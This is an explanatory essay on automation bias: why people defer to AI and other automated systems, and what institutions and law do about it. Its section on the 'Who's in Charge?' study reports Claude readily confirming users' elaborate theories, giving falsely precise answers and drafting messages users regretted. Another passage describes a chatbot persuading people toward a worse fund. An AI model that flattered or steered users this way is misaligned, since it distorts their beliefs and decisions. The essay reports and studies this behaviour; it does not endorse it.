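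The students also put little trust in each other's estimates. Their own first estimates were off by about 29 points, so another student's estimate was as good as their own. When two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, it is best to average them, which gives each a weight of 0.5. By this standard, the students in 2023 and 2024 gave ChatGPT somewhat too much weight, but they underweighted their peers by a larger margin. The students in 2025 gave ChatGPT almost exactly the right weight and still gave their peers too little. Much of the preference for AI over other people in this experiment therefore came from giving other people's estimates too little weight.

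In 2025, students gave the linguists significantly more weight than ChatGPT, although the linguists' estimates were slightly worse. The linguists had no financial incentive to be accurate, so Fu and Hanaki decline to compare their accuracy with that of the other sources. The students did not know this and apparently responded to the title of linguist. The result suggests that they thought ChatGPT had expertise, but no more than a human specialist. Students who expected their source to do well also followed it more, but frequent use of ChatGPT in daily life made no such difference.

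Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and Gerstenberg (2021) gave more than 1,100 crowdworkers equivalent suggestions from either an AI or human peers. Here too, participants' beliefs about how well humans and AI perform a task affected whether they took the advice. Those who took it used it in much the same way whichever source it came from.

When people learn how accurate their advisers are, the AI's advantage can vanish or reverse. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* describes two studies in which participants received advice from people and AI together. When the advisers were equally reliable, human advice influenced participants more than AI advice. When accuracy varied between advisers, this preference disappeared. In both studies, participants gave the most weight to their own information. A general reverence for machines would not produce these results,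 which suggest that people use the label to guess at accuracy and need it less when they know the accuracy.

The belief that an AI has no interests of its own does not fully explain why people defer to it. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked participants to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot had just as much influence when participants learned that a bank had provided it and had an interest in their choice. If people had followed the chatbot because they thought it was disinterested, this disclosure should have reduced its influence. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had significantly less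 influence than the chatbot, but the chatbot may have argued better, since it and the advisers wrote their own messages.

### Authority in conversations with Claude

Participants in these experiments received advice on a task that someone else had chosen. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of deference in ordinary use. They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's.

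The researchers define authority projection as treating the AI as an authority that offers "superior or definitive guidance". They graded it on four levels:

| Level | How the user treats the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or a peer | Disagrees freely |
| Mild | As an authority on some subjects | "you're the expert on this" |
| Moderate | Regularly places its judgement above her own | "you know better than me" |
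| Severe | As a sovereign or divine authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the severe form appeared in about 1 in 3,900 conversations, the mild form in about 1 in 175, and the moderate form, the rarest, in about 1 in 8,500. In the more serious cases, users most often treated Claude as an expert or mentor, with titles such as "Sensei". Others called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The researchers never read the conversations, and the phrases they report come from summaries that a model wrote to illustrate what users said.

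These rates are rough. The severe form may be rarer than 1 in 3,900, because some of the conversations were role-play and users in the second most common group had placed themselves above Claude, the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. However, the study counts only declared submission, and people who treat AI as an authority in the way that matters for automation bias usually don't say so. Few people who trust a chatbot more than their doctor, for example, would announce it in the chat.

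Sharma and colleagues call authority projection an "amplifying factor" because they expected it to make harm more likely without being harmful in itself. They point out that treating doctors as authorities is common and appropriate. They were concerned about "disempowerment potential", the possibility that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs or lead her to hand over her moral judgements or personal decisions. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with authority projection. In conversations with disempowerment potential, users who projected authority were also more likely to show signs that they had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. The data can't show which came first, since a person in a crisis may both look for an authority and make poor decisions.

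The study measures the potential for harm in transcripts, not actual harm. The researchers saw only single conversations, and they did not know what users valued or, in most cases, what they did afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations they found signs that the user's beliefs had actually been distorted, and in 0.018% that the user's actions had been. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". They had apparently had doubts and overruled them, as the physician did.

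Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing with them too readily. Some users asked "am I crazy?" about an elaborate theory, and Claude emphatically confirmed the theory. An AI that people treat as an authority can therefore lead them to drop doubts about their own theories, as well as doubts about the AI. The next most common risk was false precision, where Claude gave specific answers to questions that nobody could answer with certainty.

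To study changes over time, the researchers graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential and the amplifying factors both became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the new models alone can't explain it. It also appeared within individual subject areas, so a shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain it either. Users may have come to trust Claude more, different people may have been leaving ratings, or better models may have given users fewer simple failures to complain about.

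Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made moral judgements that were not their own. It stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

These ratings matter because developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which scores replies by how likely people are to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such replies, for example by asking Claude what to do, and generated 32 replies to each. They then used the preference model to choose from larger and larger sets of replies. A model that favoured disempowering replies should have chosen them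 more often as the sets grew. The rate hardly changed, so the model neither encouraged nor discouraged them. The grading was noisy, and near-identical replies sometimes received different grades.

### The comparison with Milgram

Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s are the best-known evidence that people will act against their own judgement when an authority is present. An experimenter at Yale told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In the most famous version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest level. Many objected, and the experimenter answered with set phrases such as "The experiment requires that you continue."

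Some features of automation bias resemble obedience to authority. Milgram thought that people who obey come to see themselves as carrying out another person's wishes, and so feel less responsible for the result. The students Skitka studied made more errors if they felt the aid let them hand off responsibility. Some Claude users asked the chatbot to "command" them.

But Milgram's experimenter exerted what social psychologists call normative influence, while advice from an AI is mostly informational. A diagnostic program doesn't order a physician to send her patient home or press her when she hesitates. Milgram's participants often continued while believing it was wrong, and many were visibly distressed, whereas people who follow an AI's advice usually come to believe it. Shaw and Nave's participants felt more confident with the chatbot, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Obedience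 fell to about a fifth of participants when Milgram's experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, but students in Osaka followed ChatGPT without anyone pressing them to.

The comparison fits better when an AI does set rules. In one online experiment, 977 participants could earn money by stopping coins from disappearing, but a rule required them to wait for a signal first. Waiting cost them money, and breaking the rule would have harmed nobody. When ChatGPT had set the rule, 64.3% obeyed it, compared with 63.9% when a person had. Participants may have been obeying the researchers instead, since the researchers presented the rule in both cases.

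## The view that deferring is often reasonable

People may also defer to an AI because it is more likely to be right than they are. On this view, deferring is often sound judgement, and researchers who look only at the wrong answers people accepted will mistake it for bias.

### The record of statistical rules

The evidence for this view is much older than AI assistants. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each offender, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

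*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the dispute from that study onwards. In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl had reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts, who weighed the facts in their heads, and a formula or table that combined them mechanically. He credited the experts with one win, which turned out to be a tie, and the formula or table did at least as well in all the others.

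Grove and Meehl add an analysis of 136 studies, on subjects that include medical diagnosis, parole and bankruptcy. They counted one method as better only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% correct predictions against 50%. The formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and 64 were ties. In most of the studies the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. The eight studies that favoured the experts had nothing obvious in common, so Grove and Meehl could not name a field in which experts do better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full account of this analysis, puts the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%.

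Experts predict less accurately than formulas partly because they give facts the wrong weight and partly because they weigh the same facts differently from case to case. They are more useful for gathering the facts. In a 1941 study, a scale built from 30 ratings of patients with schizophrenia predicted how they would respond to electroshock treatment. It was right for 85% of the patients who did not improve, while the hospital's psychiatrists were right for 49%. Yet some of the ratings were psychiatric impressions, so the scale relied on human judgement for some of its facts and did better only at combining them.

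This record supports deferring to a system tested on similar cases with known outcomes. A diagnostic program may have passed such a test, but a chatbot answering an unusual tax question usually has not. The studies also compared experts with formulas, and few measured what happens when an expert sees the formula's answer before deciding.

### Replacing one's own reasons

Philosophers have asked what a person should do with her own reasons when she learns that an epistemic authority, someone who is better placed to know, disagrees with her. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) reviews the debate. The most discussed position is the preemption thesis, which Linda Zagzebski defended in 2012, drawing on Joseph Raz's work on political authority. According to Zagzebski, the authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" rather than adding to them. On this view, a patient who learns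 her doctor's diagnosis can remember why she suspected something else, but she should no longer base her belief on those reasons.

Raz's argument for this is about track records. Imagine a person who is right in 70% of cases and an AI that is right in 90%. Each question has two possible answers, and their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to fail on the cases that the person gets wrong. In 100 cases the results would be:

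| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 63 | 7 |
| Person wrong | 27 | 3 |

The person and the AI disagree in 34 cases, and the AI is right in 27 of those, or 79% (0.27 ÷ 0.34). If she always follows the AI, she gets 90 answers right. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, without knowing which half to choose, she gets about 80. Compromising therefore makes her less accurate, and she matches the AI only by always deferring to it.

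### Weighing all the evidence

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that replacing one's own reasons is never the right response. More moderate critics allow it when a person knows nothing about a subject and the authority is known to be highly reliable. Lackey and these critics all prefer some form of the total evidence view, on which a person should give the authority's opinion great weight but consider it along with everything else they know.

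If the person replaces her own reasons with the AI's answer, she would be 90% sure of that answer in every case, whether or not she had reached it herself. But the table shows that the AI is right in 95% of the cases where they agree (63 of 66) and only 79% of those where they disagree. She should follow the AI either way but be much less sure of it when they disagree, which matters if she can order another test or ask a colleague. Katherine Dormandy makes the general point that an authority's word and an independent reason together support a conclusion better than the authority's word alone.

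Her own reasons can also change what she should do. People are not equally reliable in every case, and this person may have grounds for being 95% sure in one of them. The chance that the AI is right when it contradicts her is then:

(0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 ÷ 0.14, or about 32%

She should keep her answer. When there are two options and errors are independent, it is always better to choose the answer of the more reliable party, so she should trust her doubt when her well-founded confidence in this case exceeds the AI's reliability on similar cases. Her 70% average no longer matters once she has better information about this case.

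But her confidence has to be well founded. Suppose that in 200 out of 1,000 cases she feels 95% sure, and she overrules the AI whenever it contradicts her in those cases. If she is right in 95% of the 200, she raises the total from 900 right answers to 910. If she is right in only 80% of them, the total falls to 880, a loss twice as large as the gain. Even justified overruling gains little here, because the AI usually agrees with her in those cases.

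Critics of preemption also point out that an authority may not have considered what the person deferring knows. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed him. He could not tell whether the instructor had weighed the calculations behind his plan or had never thought of them.

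Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend preemption, reply that a question falls outside the authority's domain once the layperson has an equally good way of answering it. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible, a layperson who looks up on a clear night and sees nothing may trust her own eyes. Jäger objects that by this logic the astronomer would also lose authority over anyone who looked up and did see the comet. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a narrower version of the preemption thesis, which permits rational disagreement with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

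Lackey's best-known objection concerns people raised in irrational communities, who choose their authorities by the standards those communities taught them. If they replace their own reasons with a bad leader's verdicts, they have nothing left with which to correct the mistake. Jäger answers that such a leader isn't an authority, because an authority must actually be better placed to know. This defends the principle, but the follower still can't tell a real authority from a false one, and neither can someone who overestimates an AI because it is a machine.

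### Whether an AI can be an authority

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to machines. He thinks some AI systems may qualify as authorities because they are reliably better placed to judge than their users, even if they hold no beliefs and don't intend to communicate anything. The case for replacing one's own reasons with an authority's judgment then looks stronger for AI than for human experts, since a narrow AI system doesn't tire and can improve faster than a person.

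But Lange argues that the objections grow stronger too. A user who knows that a system is usually right may assume that it has already taken her reasons into account. An AI often gives wrong answers with no sign of uncertainty. If a doctor drops her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict, she has no medical reasons for her diagnosis.

Lange therefore recommends deferring to a qualified system by default, but withholding or reconsidering deference in four situations:

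- The question lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but in practice it is closer to preemption, because a user defers when none of the four conditions applies. A colleague's objection counts under the third condition only if the colleague is about as reliable as the AI. A less reliable colleague has to offer a reason that the system missed. Lange thinks few current systems qualify for default deference. Narrow medical imaging systems come close when they have had rigorous clinical validation and clinicians have a way to question odd results.

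Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reject the idea that accuracy gives an AI genuine expertise, or that people have a duty to rely on a highly accurate system. According to IBME's *New Publication*, a notice from a biomedical ethics institute in Zurich, they conclude that AI can hold only weak authority, and only in certain contexts. The calculation with the 70% person and the 90% AI doesn't depend on whether the AI has expertise or authority. People rightly believe a thermometer over their own sense of whether they have a fever, even though it isn't an expert. The question matters more when someone wants to ask the system to explain its answer, or to learn from it.

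### What the argument requires

Deferring to an AI is reasonable only if the person knows how reliable it is on the kind of case she is judging. An AI that reads 90% of scans correctly overall may read only 60% correctly when they come from an older machine. A person who is right in 70% of cases should trust her own judgment on the older machine's scans, but she can't know this if the manufacturer publishes only the overall figure.

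The 79% figure also depends on the person and the AI making errors independently. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may be correlated, because both can rest on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. If both are wrong in 8 of the 100 cases instead of 3, they disagree in only 24, and the AI is right in 22 of those, or 92%. Shared errors are therefore a further reason to side with the AI when it disagrees, but they also make the person much less useful as a check. She would be right in only 2 of the 10 cases where the AI is wrong, compared with 7 before. When the two agree, their answer is right 89% of the time, which is no better than the AI alone.

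The last requirement is a way to use facts that the AI lacks. Meehl's example was a formula that gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. A researcher then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is immobilised in a hip cast, so she should ignore the formula. Psychologists now call any such decisive fact a "broken leg".

Experts readily believe that they have found a case in which they should overrule the formula. Grove and Meehl point out that the expert and the formula score the same where they agree, so any difference between them must come from the cases in which they disagree. If experts were right in most of those, they would beat the formula overall, and they almost never do. In the 64 studies where the two tied, experts can have been right in only about half of the disagreements. Experts remember the cases where they could have corrected the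 formula and forget those where they would have replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one.

Grove and Meehl see a gap in their own argument. In many disagreements with a formula, the expert has weighed ordinary facts badly and doesn't think she has found anything special. These errors could hide the benefit of acting on genuine broken legs, the rare facts that do justify overruling the formula. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two, and advised experts to overrule a formula occasionally but to set a high threshold. A broken leg meets that threshold because anyone can verify the cast, and everyone knows what it prevents. A doctor who saw the patient move during a scan has a similar reason to overrule. A doctor who thinks the patient "doesn't look ill" has a much weaker reason, although it may feel just as convincing.

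A chatbot user can also type in the missing fact and see whether the answer changes, as Lange suggests. If the answer stays the same, she can no longer assume that the AI disagrees only because it didn't know that fact.

### Experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations, like d), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). If people were good at combining their own knowledge with an AI's, the two together should beat either alone.

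The average conceals opposite results. When the AI was better than the person, the combination fell well short of the AI (g = −0.54). When the person was better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Two tasks from one experiment illustrate this:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

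Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own answer. Participants would have done better on the hotel reviews if they had deferred every time, as Raz's argument implies they should. But always deferring on the bird task would have lowered participants' accuracy by 17 percentage points compared with using their judgement.

Guo and colleagues found a more extreme case when they re-analysed another experiment on hotel reviews. In almost every version of the experiment, participants would have done better if they had always followed the AI. Even an ideal decision-maker who saw both the AI's answer and the participant's would have done only slightly better than that, because the participants' answers added so little information to the AI's.

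Going by these results, participants would have done better to defer when the AI was better, but that comparison assumes somebody knows in advance whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Participants often had no way to find out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers during the task. With this feedback, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it they tended to do worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and no study had varied feedback experimentally, so this is only weak evidence that feedback helps. It is consistent with the view that people need to know how reliable the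 AI is before anyone can expect them to defer at the right times.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 results included the AI's performance on its own, and in these, people with AI again did worse than people or AI, whichever did better alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread designs. The overall pattern agrees with the earlier, manual analysis, so a large error in it is less likely. But the pooled figures mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so they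 are a poor guide to any particular job.

### Rare errors and the loss of a check

Always deferring to an AI can raise accuracy and still do more harm, because accuracy doesn't reflect how serious each error is. Suppose a hospital's doctors read 950 of 1,000 scans correctly, and their 50 errors are all false alarms. An AI reads 990 correctly, but it raises eight false alarms and misses two cancers that the doctors would have caught. If the doctors always defer, accuracy rises from 95% to 99%. But if missing a cancer is as bad as 50 false alarms, the total harm rises from the equivalent of 50 false alarms to 108.

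The hospital could avoid most of this by letting doctors overrule the AI only when they see a cancer that it missed. But it can write such a rule only if it knows which errors the AI makes, and errors that occur twice in 1,000 scans may not show up in a validation study of a few hundred. A doctor who forms her own opinion may notice them first. When many hospitals use the same software, they also share its mistakes, whereas individual doctors have different blind spots.

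Always deferring also hides changes in the AI's reliability. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the AI's accuracy on its images drops to 60%, doctors who form their own judgements will start to disagree with it far more often, which is the quickest way to discover the problem. If doctors always defer, the hospital may not learn that the good record that justified deferring is out of date until patients return with advanced disease. Doctors can avoid this while still acting on the AI's answer if they record when they disagree with it.

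## The view that institutions leave people little room to disagree

On the institutional view, people defer to AI at work because recording a disagreement takes time and can count against them. An employee who doubts the system's answer can accept it with a click but has to justify an override in writing. She has a few minutes for each case, and she expects her managers to blame whoever departed from the system. Such pressure is normative, so it can change what she does without changing what she believes.

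Suppose a benefits officer thinks there is a chance q that the software is right about a claim. F is the blame she would face for following it when it is wrong, O is the blame for overriding it when it is right, and k is the work of justifying an override. She protects herself best by following the software when:

(1 − q) × F < q × O + k

Suppose a reviewer wants to minimize blame, and overriding the software takes no extra work. If wrongly overriding it and wrongly following it bring equal blame, she should follow it whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong. If wrongly overriding it brings four times as much blame, she should follow it whenever she thinks it has more than a 20% chance of being right, so she would approve a decision she is 75% sure is wrong. Any paperwork required for an override lowers the threshold further.

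Some agencies do make it harder to override a program than to agree with it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a program to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and staff who override it need a written justification and a supervisor's approval. The rule is defensible, since experts who overrule a formula are often wrong to do so. One evaluation found that staff still overrode many of the program's errors.

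### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system's failure although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the instruments led the operators to think there was too much water. They shut off the backup pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. They paid less attention to the designers, who had given the control room no direct indicator of the cooling water level, or to the managers, who had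 known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her. The car's own safety features would probably have stopped it in time, but they were off while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

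Only some of these cases give operators a reason to defer. The public blamed the Three Mile Island operators for overriding the automation, so other operators would learn to leave it alone. But the Uber driver took the blame for failing to step in, so others would learn to intervene sooner. The formula depends on whether O is larger than F. In an office it often will be, because an override is one person's decision, while an employee who followed the software can say that her colleagues would have done the same. Elish studies how people assign blame after an accident and doesn't test whether operators defer because they foresee that blame.

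Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

### Rules that require human oversight

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee its decisions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone approve each output. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement but don't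 define it precisely.

Green argues that most research finds people unable to do what rules on human oversight of algorithms require. They are poor at judging which outputs are wrong, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse. But these rules make an algorithm look safe, so an agency can adopt one that it should have improved or rejected. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency's leaders and the vendor can blame the official who approved the output. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of a program that assesses job seekers, but told critics that it was only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

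In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some.

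European and British regulators have suggested treating a decision as fully automated if officials agree with the algorithm too often. This gives officials a reason to disagree, but it doesn't help them recognize when the algorithm is wrong. If an algorithm is right in 95 of 100 cases and officials override it in 20, at least 15 of those overrides are mistakes.

Green's evidence better supports the claim that human oversight is unreliable than the claim that officials have no room to disagree. He reports that American judges regularly override risk scores, usually to detain people whom the program would have released. Fear of blame may still influence them, because a judge can expect public anger if someone they release commits a violent crime, while few people notice a needless detention. If so, fear of blame leads these judges to override the program, even though it leads the benefits officer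 to follow one.

Green wants the main check to come before an agency uses an algorithm. The agency would have to justify its choice in writing, show evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm effectively, and obtain approval after a public review. The benefits officer would then no longer be the main protection against a program that her agency should not have bought.

### The Post Office Horizon affair

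In the British Post Office affair, many people disagreed with a computer system, but for years their objections did not help them. The system, Horizon, was accounting software, not AI. The Post Office began installing it in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters ran many of these branches under contract, and the Post Office held them liable for any shortfall Horizon showed in their branch.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs sometimes made the Horizon software show shortfalls that did not exist. Some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew this before the roll-out. Sub-postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had the software, and members of Parliament later took up their cause. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could be wrong. The Post Office nevertheless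 "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

Between 2000 and 2013, the Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute sub-postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales. It argued that the money was really missing and that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain the loss. Other authorities brought similar cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held thousands responsible for losses. Williams estimates that courts acquitted only about 7.5% of those prosecuted. The Post Office kept defending Horizon until about 555 claimants sued it together and a judge accepted their main arguments in 2019. According to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026), the government has quashed 611 convictions under a 2024 law, and claimants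 had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026.

English law made Horizon harder to challenge. *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a UK government call for evidence, explains how the rules on computer evidence changed. A 1984 law required anyone who relied on a computer's record in court to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this requirement. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly. If a defendant can show that it may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working correctly.

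Such a presumption spares prosecutors from proving in every case that the device worked, including in the many driving cases that depend on computer evidence. But it also meant that a sub-postmaster had to cast doubt on the software when she could see only her own accounts. Fujitsu and the Post Office had the evidence she needed, because they held the technical records and knew how many other branches had complained.

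The presumption is also misleading when wrongdoing is rare. Suppose a system keeps accurate accounts for 9,990 of 10,000 branches and reports a false shortfall at each of the other 10. If sub-postmasters are stealing at 10 of the branches with accurate accounts, the system reports 20 shortfalls. A court that presumes the system was working would be wrong in half of the resulting trials, even though the system is accurate for 99.9% of branches.

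Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, told the government that the presumption had led to miscarriages of justice. But the old rule might not have prevented them, because the Post Office could have asked Fujitsu to state that Horizon was working properly, and a court that trusted Fujitsu might have accepted the statement. The UK government proposed that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings.

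It is not yet clear how much of the affair was automation bias. A manager who dismissed every complaint out of sincere belief in Horizon showed the bias, while one who knew about the bugs and defended the figures anyway was protecting the organisation. Williams has left the detailed evidence on who knew what to later volumes, which he wrote in July 2026 were still some months from completion (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). Police have interviewed 13 of their 53 people of interest under caution, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. Whatever the managers believed, the sub-postmasters had to complain to the organisation that was prosecuting them.

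### Arrests after a face-recognition match

Police use face-recognition software to compare a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and find the people who look most like him. The software can return a close match even if the suspect isn't in the database, so a match is a reason to investigate someone and not proof that he was at the scene.

In August 2025, The New York Times reported that New York police had arrested a Brooklyn man that April after a woman in Manhattan told them a delivery worker had exposed himself to her. She described the worker as about 5 feet 6 inches tall and about 160 pounds. The police ran a surveillance camera image through facial recognition software, which returned several men, including the Brooklyn man. They put him in a photo line-up, and the woman picked him out. He was 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed about 230 pounds, and his phone data later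 placed him about 12 miles away at the time. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

The police had the woman's description before they arrested him, and could have looked into where he had been that day. They may have thought her identification settled the matter, but it was not independent of the match, since the software had selected him because he resembled the man in the surveillance image. A witness who sees a lookalike in a line-up is likely to make the same mistake as the software. Detectives also trust mistaken witnesses in cases without software, so automation bias may be only part of the explanation. New York's police department tells officers that a match alone does not justify an arrest, and the line-up met that requirement without testing whether the match was right.

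Green describes an earlier case in Detroit, in which police arrested a man because of a match that was clearly wrong. The software vendors blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet by the chief's own account, as Green reports it, the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green regards the chief and the vendors as more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to use such a system. The officers fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, but disciplining them for following the software too readily gave other officers a reason to check its matches.

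Officers may also believe the software. In London, police using live face recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Fear of blame does not explain this, because the officers were mistaken about the evidence itself. Removing the penalty for disagreeing would help only officers who already had doubts.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many that organisations use in policing, hiring and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on them too much. The overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations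 using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

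Knowing about the bias can help people who would otherwise not have checked. In Skitka's second experiment, a lesson about omission and commission errors prevented about a third of the commission errors but did not reduce omission errors. A person also can't tell which outputs are wrong just from knowing about the bias.

The power to override has a similar limit. The benefits officer in the formula already had that power, but she followed the software because overriding it would have been too great a burden. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for each review or forbid managers to penalise a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong. An organisation could argue that it meets the requirement for "authority" while giving staff two minutes per case. Regulators could answer that authority nobody has time to use is not real, but the article doesn't settle the question, so they and the courts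 would have to.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face from surveillance video. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Where EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, so the rule may not apply in some of the cases where a false match does the most harm.

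If two officers each independently spot half of all false matches, only a quarter will get past both. But if both officers only compare the two faces, they may accept the same lookalike for the same reason, and the second check adds little. In the Brooklyn case, a second officer would have helped by comparing the man's height with the woman's description. Working in pairs did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiment.

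### Whether accountability reduces the bias

Institutional pressure cannot be the only cause of deference, because Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers without a boss, a quota or any liability. A time limit didn't make them follow wrong answers more often, although rushed reviews may do more harm at work, where checks take longer.

Making people answer for their decisions can reduce the bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that students using an automated aid made fewer errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Similar attempts to make professional pilots accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because pilots already feel responsible for people's lives.

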